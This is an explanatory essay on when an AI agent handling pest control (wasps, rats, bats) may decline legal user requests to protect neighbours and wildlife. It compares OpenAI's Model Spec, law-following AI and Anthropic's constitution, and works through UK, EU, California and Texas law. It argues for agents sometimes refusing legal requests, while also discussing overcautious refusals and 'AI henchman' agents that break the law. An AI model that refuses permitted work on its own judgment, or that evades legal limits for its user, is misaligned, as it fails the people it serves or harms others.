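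The objection that an agent would be imposing a moral code is right about bullfights but weaker for wasp nests. Almost everyone agrees that a neighbour's ruined cabbages matter, but nobody knows whether losing the nest would let caterpillars ruin any. An agent that refused to have the nest destroyed would mostly be imposing a guess about caterpillars, not a moral code. A guess is a poor reason to overrule somebody, but better evidence could solve that problem.

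### What an agent can learn when a user insists

A user who hears about the harm and still wants to go ahead has given the agent some information. Suppose that 100 users ask for a nest to be destroyed, and that each nest is worth $20 to the neighbours. Ninety of the users would gain only $10 more from destroying the nest than from their next-best option. The other ten work in their sheds every day and would gain $100, but they haven't explained this to the agent. The average gain is:

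*(90 × $10 + 10 × $100) ÷ 100 = $19*

If the agent had to treat all 100 alike, refusing would look slightly better than complying. But suppose that it first mentions the caterpillars and offers a mower, and that 60 of the 90 users with little to gain accept. The other 30 insist, along with all ten who need their sheds. The average gain among those who insist is:

*(30 × $10 + 10 × $100) ÷ 40 = $32.50*

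Complying is now better, even though the wasps are worth as much as before. The agent doesn't have to find out which users work in a shed, because the users with the most at stake are the least likely to give in.

This argument assumes that people with less to gain are more likely to change their minds, which is plausible but not certain. Some people insist because they don't care about their neighbours. The argument also works only for fairly small harms, because a user's insistence is evidence only of their own gain. If destroying each nest would cost the neighbours $2,000, an average gain of $32.50 would be far too small to justify it.

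A refusal also prevents less harm than it appears to. If nine out of ten users who are refused call a pest controller instead, refusing prevents an average of $2 of the $20 harm and annoys all ten. For a $2,000 harm, it would prevent an average of $200, which might well be worth the annoyance.

### A rule that users can now override

OpenAI's rule on side effects comes closest to protecting the neighbours, but it changed in October 2026. The October 2025 version required models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer methods that cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users". It was a root rule, so neither users nor developers could switch it off. The new version makes it a user-level principle, according to the changelog that Mowshowitz quotes, and users can now explicitly override it.

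Neither version of the rule protects the nest itself, because the user's goal is to destroy it. The rule applies only to the method, such as the choice of poison.

Suppose a user writes, "Use the cheapest spray. I don't care about the bees next door." In 2025, that user was asking the agent to ignore a rule that users could not change. Under the 2026 version, the agent can comply if the spraying is legal.

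OpenAI explains that only explicit instructions override user-level defaults, so that the defaults don't "quietly drift based on vibes". A user who types only "get rid of the wasps" hasn't overridden any default, so the agent should still look for a contractor who treats only the nest.

The change may make little difference in practice. Mowshowitz regrets it, but reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, didn't consider it a functional change given what users could already do. The 2025 text gives this view some support, because it let a user and an agent agree on "acceptable side effects" before a task began. But its examples were time, money, data and access, which are mostly the user's to give up. It left unclear whether a user could accept the death of somebody else's bees. Making the rule a user-level default seems to allow this.

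Developers may matter more than users here, because they can also override user-level defaults and their instructions outrank a user's. A user who overrides a default puts one neighbour's bees at risk. If a chain of pest controllers told its booking agent always to choose the cheapest spray, that instruction would apply to every customer, and the customers might never know about it.

The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is broader in some ways. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists harm minimisation and care among the five values. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects. An agent following the new version should therefore probably consider other people at least as often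 as before, unless it is told not to.

Some limits remain firm. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's red lines are unchanged, but they concern harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. Users also can't override the 2025 rules' requirement that models stay within the law. A new note bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent that can't buy a banned poison presumably can't hire a contractor to use it either. None of these limits would protect the neighbour's bees from a legal spray if the user insisted on it. Constantin says the firm limits apply only where people need protection, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

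### The case for counting third parties

In 2024, Iason Gabriel and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, proposed that an AI assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of four parties (the assistant itself, its user, its developer or society) at another's expense. An assistant can fail by serving its user in ways that harm society, but also by restricting its user too much for the sake of a collective goal.

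This rules out both complete deference and refusing every request with a net cost to others. How much an agent may refuse depends on what counts as "disproportionately", which the proposal doesn't quantify. Costing the neighbours $2,000 to save the user $10 seems disproportionate, but costing them $20 hardly does.

People who want agents to give outsiders more weight also argue that no default is neutral. Booking a pest controller whenever a user mentions wasps reflects a position on how much the neighbours matter, even if nobody at the company discussed it. On this view, a company should choose its defaults deliberately, explain them and let users opt out. One suggestion is to base them on what most experts in ethics think.

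That suggestion raises the question of whose morals the agent follows. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. An agent that planned meals by the ethicists' view would side with a small profession against most of its users.

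The opt-out makes the proposal much less intrusive, though. An agent that considers outsiders until its user says otherwise is close to what OpenAI now asks for on side effects. The two sides then disagree more about the defaults than about whether an agent should ever overrule its user.

Anthropic goes a little further and asks Claude, in its constitution, to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and how much difference Claude's help makes. Anthropic also criticises models that refuse reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model that judges cases this way could refuse a legal request that isn't on any list of prohibited ones, but users would find its refusals harder to predict.

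European regulators have taken some notice of animals. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists "non-human welfare" among examples of risks that companies should consider when they look for "systemic" risks from their most capable models. It isn't one of the four risks that every company signing the chapter must assess, which concern biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

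Signing the code is one voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for large-scale effects of highly capable models, so the loss of one wasp nest wouldn't count. A default behavior that wiped out wasps across a whole country conceivably might, but the company would then have to assess and reduce the risk. The code doesn't tell an agent to refuse requests, and the phrase "non-human welfare" doesn't cover the gardener.

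### The law as a middle position

Human agents have had to weigh loyalty against harm to others for centuries. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to follow the principal's lawful instructions but not unlawful ones. An agent who wrongfully injures somebody is personally liable, even if the principal ordered the act.

An agent is liable to a third party only for breaching a duty owed to that person. A human assistant who knowingly hired a reckless sprayer might have to compensate the beekeeper next door, but would almost certainly owe the gardener nothing for the loss of the wasps, because householders have no general duty to keep wasps for other people's benefit. An AI agent can't be sued under current law, so a claim would have to be against the user, the contractor or the company behind the agent.

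In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They call this "law-following AI", and they call a loyal agent that will break the law for its principal an "AI henchman". They worry that henchmen would free criminals and governments from needing human accomplices, who may refuse to help or later testify. They also suggest that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights.

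Relying on the law is a good answer to the critics of the bullfight test. Travel to Israel and political flyers are legal in most places, and making anthrax weapons isn't, so an agent can tell them apart without having a view on the Middle East. The public can also see what the law is, argue about it and vote to change it, which it can't do with the moral opinions of an AI company's staff.

But an agent can't simply look up whether something is legal. No statute may mention spraying a flower bed, yet a court could still find that a contractor was negligent because he knew there were beehives behind the fence. The agent would have to predict the court's decision. It would also need a policy on acts that merely oblige the user to pay compensation, and on trivial offences. If a town required a $5 permit for treating any wasp nest, a law-following agent would have to get the permit first, even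 if going without one harmed nobody. (Laws on wildlife and pesticides vary a great deal between countries, which makes this harder.)

### When a serious harm is legal

The vulture collapse is a hard case for an agent that relies on the law. Suppose a farmer had asked an agent to order diclofenac for a sick cow in 2005, after researchers had identified the drug as the cause of the collapse but before India banned its veterinary use. The order would have been legal even though the harm was serious and well established, although nobody had yet estimated how many people would die as a result.

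Even one order could matter, because many vultures feed on the same carcass. Rhys Green and colleagues calculated in 2004 that a lethal dose in fewer than 1 in 100 carcasses was enough to cause the collapse. By contrast, losing one more wasp nest usually changes very little.

A law-following agent would have placed the order in 2005 and refused a year or two later, though the drug was equally poisonous to vultures on both dates. An agent under OpenAI's current rules would have warned the farmer and looked for a less harmful way to help. Switching painkillers wasn't an easy solution before early 2006, when researchers showed that an alternative, meloxicam, was safe for vultures. But the vultures were in danger only if the cow died soon after treatment and the farmer left the body out for them, so the agent could have ordered the drug and asked the farmer to bury the cow if it died within the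 next week or so.

If the farmer had refused to bury the cow, an agent following OpenAI's rules could still have ordered the drug, assuming no firm limit applied. An agent that counted third parties properly should have declined, which seems right because burying a cow is much less trouble than replacing a flock of slow-breeding birds.

China's sparrow campaign shows a different weakness. The government wanted people to kill sparrows, so an agent that looked only at legality would have had no objection. It might still have been free to refuse, since a rule against breaking the law doesn't require an agent to do everything legal. But it would have needed some other reason, and the officials in charge would probably have written its rules.

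The table applies the three positions to several requests. The answers are inferences, since nobody has published rulings on cases like these. The answers in the middle column are based only on the law.

| Request | OpenAI's 2026 rules | Law-following AI | Counting third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy one ordinary wasp nest | Book it | Book it | Book it, perhaps with a remark |
| Destroy it without a permit that the town requires | Decline until there is a permit | Decline until there is a permit | The harm alone gives no reason to decline |
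| Use a spray that will probably kill a neighbour's bees | Suggest another contractor, but book the spray if it is legal and the user insists | Depends on whether a court would find negligence | Decline that contractor and offer another |
| Order diclofenac in 2005 for a farmer who won't bury the cow | Warn the farmer, then order it | Order it | Decline |
| Order diclofenac for a cow after the ban | Decline | Decline | Decline |
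| Poison a neighbour's beehives | Decline | Decline | Decline |

A law-following agent stops deferring only when the user asks for something illegal. OpenAI's rules add some extremely severe harms, even if they are legal. Below that level, the user can still insist on a legal action even if its harm is severe, well established and permanent. An agent that also counts third parties can refuse a legal request, but it should do so only when the harm meets all three of those conditions. If a harm is severe but very unlikely, or certain but trivial, a warning or a gentler method is usually enough. If somebody can undo the harm later, the agent has less reason to overrule the user now.

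Under all three positions, an agent would agree to have an ordinary wasp nest destroyed. The positions differ most over the spray. If the bees are worth $200 and the spray has a 30% to 80% chance of killing them, the expected harm is $60 to $160. The user saves only $15 by hiring the contractor who sprays instead of one who treats just the nest, so even the lowest estimate of the harm is larger than the saving.

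That would be a reasonable general test for declining something legal. It is stricter than comparing the agent's best guesses, and it should be, because an agent often misjudges what its user needs. Under this test, the agent would defer to the user about one nest, since the user's gain could easily exceed the harm. For the spray, the agent would decline one step and book the other contractor if the user agrees.

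The test doesn't remove the objection about whose morals the agent enforces, but a company can reduce it by publishing the kinds of legal request its agent will decline. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing its rules lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or deliberate, and debate it. A user who dislikes the rule about sprays can complain to the company, switch to another agent or ring the contractor.

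## How would an agent handle wasps, rats and bats?

Suppose a user in England asks an agent to get rid of wasps in the shed, rats in the kitchen and bats in the loft. Whether to remove the wasps depends mostly on who lives in the house. The rats have to go, so the agent only has to decide how. The law largely determines what the user can do about the bats. The advice for each case is an inference from biology, monitoring data and law.

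### Wasps in the shed

The agent should first check the date, because a colony of common wasps, the species people in Britain meet most often, lives for less than a year. A queen leaves her winter shelter in spring, builds a small papery nest and raises the first workers herself (Watts, 2025). Those workers gradually take over the nest while she goes on laying eggs. According to the British Pest Control Association (BPCA), the nest starts out about the size of a golf ball and can hold around 5,000 wasps at the peak of summer. The colony then produces males and new queens. Big Wasp Survey's *All About Wasps* says the remaining workers die off in late summer and early autumn, and only the young queens live through the winter.

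A user who finds a wasp nest in their shed in January doesn't need a pest controller, because the nest is empty. In late September, the agent can suggest waiting a few weeks. In June, waiting is a lot to ask, because the user could have to give up the shed for the whole summer.

The benefit to the neighbours also changes over the year. Adult wasps live mainly on nectar and other sugary food, but they catch insects to feed their larvae (Buglife, *Common Wasp*). Once a colony has no larvae left, it probably does very little to protect anyone's cabbages. The neighbours would therefore lose a summer of pest control if a nest were destroyed in June, but almost none in late September, when the user also has little to gain from destroying it.

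For most people, a wasp sting is only painful. But someone with a sting allergy can go into anaphylaxis, a sudden reaction that can make it hard to breathe and can kill. Deaths are rare. NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, has estimated that bee and wasp stings kill between two and nine people a year in the UK. The danger falls mostly on people with allergies, so an allergic child's risk is higher than the average. A disturbed nest is also riskier than a single wasp, since many wasps may sting at once.

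Pest controllers earn money by destroying wasp nests, but BPCA (2018) advises leaving nests alone where possible because wasps eat garden pests. It accepts stings and anaphylaxis as reasons for treatment, but thinks people should destroy a nest out of fear only in extreme circumstances. An agent shouldn't hold its user to that standard for fear, because fear can keep someone out of their own garden for months, and the user can judge that better than the agent can.

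If the user hasn't explained the problem, the agent needs to ask one question: "Is anyone at home allergic to stings, and could you all keep away from the shed until autumn?" The answer usually decides between the options:

- If someone is allergic, or the nest is beside a door or a play area, the agent should book the earliest visit it can.
- If the shed is at the bottom of the garden and nobody needs it, the agent can mention the caterpillars once and offer to leave the nest alone, then book the visit if the user still wants it gone.

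Relocating a wasp nest is seldom a good compromise. Somebody in protective clothing has to cut the nest free without crushing it, then move it far enough away that the wasps don't fly back, to a site where they won't bother anyone else. That may be worth trying with a small nest in May, but in August it means handling thousands of wasps to save a colony that will die within a couple of months anyway.

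When the agent books a treatment, it should choose a contractor who treats only the nest. It shouldn't order wasp spray for an allergic user to use alone, even if the spray is much cheaper than a visit. After the visit, it should pass on the contractor's advice about how long people should keep away, since wasps that were out hunting will keep returning for a while.

### Rats in the kitchen

An agent can help a user get rid of kitchen rats without checking whether the rats benefit the neighbours. *Why rodent control is important*, from the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates rat poison in Great Britain, lists the diseases rats carry, the food they spoil and the wiring they damage, which can start fires. Removing them quickly probably helps the neighbours too.

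The harm to others comes from the poison. Most rat poisons are anticoagulants, which stop blood from clotting. Second-generation anticoagulants are stronger than the older kind and stay in an animal's liver for months. A rat that eats one takes several days to die, and an owl, kite or fox may eat the rat in the meantime. Wood mice and bank voles also eat the bait and pass the poison on to predators.

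Ozaki, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Second Generation Anticoagulant Rodenticides (SGARs) in Mammals and Predatory Birds*, compared residues in the livers of animals that people had found dead across the UK. Average levels were lowest in birds that hunt other birds, at 13 billionths of a gram per gram of liver in peregrine falcons and 25 to 60 in sparrowhawks. Barn owls averaged 63 to 96 and tawny owls 86 to 109. Scavengers and generalists had the most, and foxes had more than the birds in that group. (The samples come from different years, so the comparison is rough.)

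In most species the total had risen over time, largely because of one poison, brodifacoum. In 2015 and 2016, regulators began to allow brodifacoum and two similar poisons around the outside of buildings as well as indoors. Residues in red kites and buzzards have kept rising since. But the industry launched a scheme to promote careful use at about the same time, and rats in some places have become resistant to the milder poisons, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to the new rules. HSE's *Changes to authorised anticoagulant rodenticide uses* (2025) reports that total residues in barn owls, by contrast, have stayed at 2016 levels, although brodifacoum makes up a larger share.

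### Do the residues harm owls?

Rodenticide residue in an owl doesn't prove that the poison harmed it. About 85% of British barn owls carry residues, usually at very low levels, according to a BPCA report on the industry's monitoring. Researchers who watched at least 130 nests a year found no link between residues and how well the owls bred. Pest Magazine reports that, for the second year running, rodenticide may have contributed to only one in 100 owl deaths. Most of the owls had starved or collided with vehicles.

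These findings are reassuring but don't rule out substantial harm. The samples are small. *Second generation anticoagulant rodenticide residues in barn owls 2022*, for example, covers 88 birds that died that year. Finding one poisoning death in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of up to about 5%. People are also more likely to find an owl beside a road than one that bled to death in a barn, and a bird weakened by poison might be more likely to starve or fly into a car. Barn owls carry less poison than scavengers, so their breeding success is weak evidence about kites or foxes.

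The 2019 rodent control manual from the Chartered Institute of Environmental Health says that anticoagulants fail conventional regulatory risk assessments and occasionally kill animals they weren't meant for (CIEH (2020)). On this evidence, exposure is widespread among predators and some die, but nobody knows how many. Poison in one kitchen adds very little to the total, but a company whose agent orders it for every user with rats is responsible for much more harm.

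### Which poisons an agent can buy

California has the strictest of the rules considered here. A 2020 law banned almost all uses of second-generation anticoagulants, according to *California Places Further Restrictions on Rodenticides*, from the University of California's agriculture division. In 2024 the state extended the ban to every anticoagulant. Raftery (2024), in *New California Law Provides Strongest Rat Poison Restrictions in Nation*, cites state tests that found exposure in 88% of birds of prey and 95% of mountain lions. The Los Angeles Times' *California enacts unprecedented ban on rat poisons* (2024) notes exemptions for farming and public health emergencies. For the uses that remain legal, a certified applicator must apply the poison or supervise the work, according to San Mateo County. An agent therefore can't order anticoagulant bait for a kitchen in California.

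The Californian law also gives reasons beyond what owls do for people. Its text, on LegiScan's *CA AB2552*, cites the pain and fear that poison causes the animals themselves and states that they have "a right to a life free of poison".

In Great Britain, householders can still buy some anticoagulant rat poisons, but HSE limits them to products used in a bait box, indoors or around buildings. Since January 2025, nobody has been allowed to use second-generation anticoagulants in open areas away from buildings. Since January 2026, suppliers have been allowed to sell professional products only to people who can show approved training or membership of an approved scheme. An agent mustn't get around this by falsely declaring that its user is a pest controller.

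Ozaki and colleagues quote the official definition of indoor use, which excludes cases where rats living outside can move freely to the bait. Kitchen rats often come in from a drain or a garden, so a product labelled for indoor use only may be the wrong one, even though the bait would sit under the sink.

The European Union still allows seven anticoagulants. Regulators know these are hazardous, but they reapproved brodifacoum in 2017 because other methods might not control rats well enough alone (EurLexa). A later decision postponed the expiry of all seven approvals to 31 December 2026 (EUR-Lex), so an agent dealing with rats in Lyon in January 2027 will need to check the current rules rather than rely on its training. National authorities can also set different conditions for individual products. HSE is reconsidering the British products too, and in *GB Biocidal Products Regulation (GB BPR)*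 it asked for evidence on whether safer alternatives would work.

### Traps and blocked holes

HSE advises people to consider other methods before poison, and cites the principle that products which kill animals capable of feeling pain should be a last resort. It suggests putting mesh over openings, metal plates on doors and barriers over drainpipes, and leaving less food lying about. Blocking the way in also protects the user best in the long run, because poison kills the rats already there but leaves the hole open for others.

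Traps deal with the rats already inside. A snap trap usually kills at once, leaves a body the user can find and doesn't poison owls, but somebody has to check it regularly and keep it away from children and pets. A live trap leaves the user with a live rat, and releasing it nearby only passes the problem to somebody else. Glue traps are worse, and using one on rats in England without a licence is an offence. According to the BPCA, undercover footage in 2025 showed shops still selling them and advising customers on illegal uses, so an agent can't assume that a product is legal to use because shops sell it.

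Before booking anything, the agent should ask where the rats seem to be getting in and whether small children or pets use the kitchen. If the user rents, it should also suggest checking whether the landlord has to pay. It could then write:

> A pest controller can come tomorrow to set traps and seal the gap around your waste pipe, for £180. Poison would cost less, but rats can die inside the walls, and owls and foxes sometimes eat the poisoned ones. If traps don't work, he can put poison in locked boxes. Shall I book him?

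The user has their own reasons to prefer this, so the agent isn't asking them to give up much. If the traps fail, poison becomes reasonable, because a family can't be expected to live with rats to protect an owl. The agent should then book someone trained to use it and ask them to remove the leftover bait and any dead rats they find. It should not order professional poison for the user or scatter loose bait in the garden.

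### Bats in the loft

The third message says, "There are bats in my loft. Find someone to get rid of them and block the hole." An agent that had just dealt with the rats might try to book the same contractor, which in England could make the user guilty of a crime.

The government's guidance, *Bats*, says it is illegal to deliberately kill, injure or capture a bat, to disturb one in its roost, to damage or destroy the roost or to block the way into it. The penalty is up to six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The law protects the roost even when the bats are away, as Historic England's *Buildings, Bats and the Law* points out, so filling the hole with foam after they leave is also illegal. Other parts of the UK have similar protections under their own rules.

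Householders have a narrow exception. *Exceptions to s. 9*, part of the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981, excuses some acts inside a home that would otherwise count as disturbing bats or interfering with a roost. Outside the living area, such as in a loft that nobody lives in, householders can rely on the exception only if they first tell the official conservation body what they plan to do and give it a reasonable time to advise them. The exception doesn't cover killing bats, and separate regulations from 2017 also protect roosts.

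The user should call an adviser at the National Bat Helpline on 0345 1300 228. The Bat Conservation Trust, a charity, runs it for Natural England, the conservation body for England. Heard (2026) says in *The Bat Advice Service (BAS)* that the helpline gives free advice to householders who are worried about bats, considering pest control or planning small repairs. Some callers have to wait for a volunteer to inspect the house before they get written advice. Natural England plans to move much of this service online before March 2027, so an agent should check which service is running. In Wales, the user should contact Natural Resources Wales or a local bat group.

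The agent should find out whether the animals really are bats, since mice also leave small dark droppings in lofts. It should also ask what bothers the user. Someone who can't stand the smell may be happy with a sheet under the roost to catch droppings, if the helpline agrees, while someone with a leaking roof needs a roofer at a time of year that suits the bats. A good reply refuses the illegal part and gets on with the rest:

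> I can't book anyone to remove the bats or block the hole, because that's a criminal offence here without a licence. The National Bat Helpline gives free advice on 0345 1300 228. Is the problem the noise, the droppings or something else? I can put together the details for your call.

The agent may look for a bat surveyor or get a quote for the roof, but it shouldn't let any work start in the loft before the user has had advice. That includes insulation and timber treatment, which can harm bats even when the user isn't trying to get rid of them. If the user insists on blocking the hole, the agent should still decline, and it shouldn't hire a handyman to do it either.

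### The same bats in Texas

Texas has much weaker protection for bats in buildings. Its wildlife rules generally forbid killing bats, but anyone may move, trap or kill them without a permit if they are in or on a building that people occupy. Federal law still protects endangered species.

Texas law leaves the choice to the user, so an agent there has to consider the consequences. The user can usually get the bats out of the loft without killing them. A contractor fits a one-way flap over the entrance so that the bats can leave to feed but can't get back in, then seals the hole once they are out. This has to wait until the young can fly, or they will starve in the loft and their bodies will smell.

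The agent should book the flap installation and decline to book anyone who would poison the colony. Poisoning might save the user a few weeks, but it could kill most of the bats in the area, which breed slowly and eat insects that farmers would otherwise spray. Because the flap still removes the bats, refusing to poison them inconveniences the user far less than refusing to remove them would.

### Changing one fact

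Small changes can reverse the answer to one request and leave another untouched.

| Request | What changes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Wasps | A child with a sting allergy plays by the shed | Books the first available visit and doesn't mention caterpillars |
| Wasps | The nest is in a loft where bats roost | Has the user call the bat helpline before anyone sprays |
| Rats | A toddler crawls around the kitchen | Still has them removed, but insists on traps in locked boxes |
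| Rats | The traps have failed for three weeks | Books a trained contractor to use poison |
| Bats | A child is terrified of them | Still won't book a removal, but helps the user get advice the same day |
| Bats | One has flown into the living room | Explains how to let it out, and calls the helpline if it seems hurt |

The second row is easy to miss. Insecticide can harm bats, which may roost in lofts, so an agent that treats wasps in a loft like wasps in a shed could arrange illegal pest control while carrying out an ordinary request.

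If the user begins with, "No warnings, no lectures, just get it done," the agent should leave out the remark about caterpillars and book the wasp visit, still with a contractor who treats only the nest. For the rats, it can drop the sentence about owls and book the traps. If the user has asked for poison, an agent in England can order a legal household product, but one in California can't order an anticoagulant. For the bats, the instruction doesn't change what the agent will book. The agent also has to explain why, because a user who doesn't know about the law may block the hole themselves.

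An order like this can't reasonably cover a serious danger to the user. If a user in Texas mentions that she woke up with a bat in her bedroom, the agent should tell her to call a doctor straight away and to keep the bat shut in the room for testing if she can do so without touching it. Bats can carry rabies, their bites can be too small to notice, and the disease is almost always fatal once symptoms begin.
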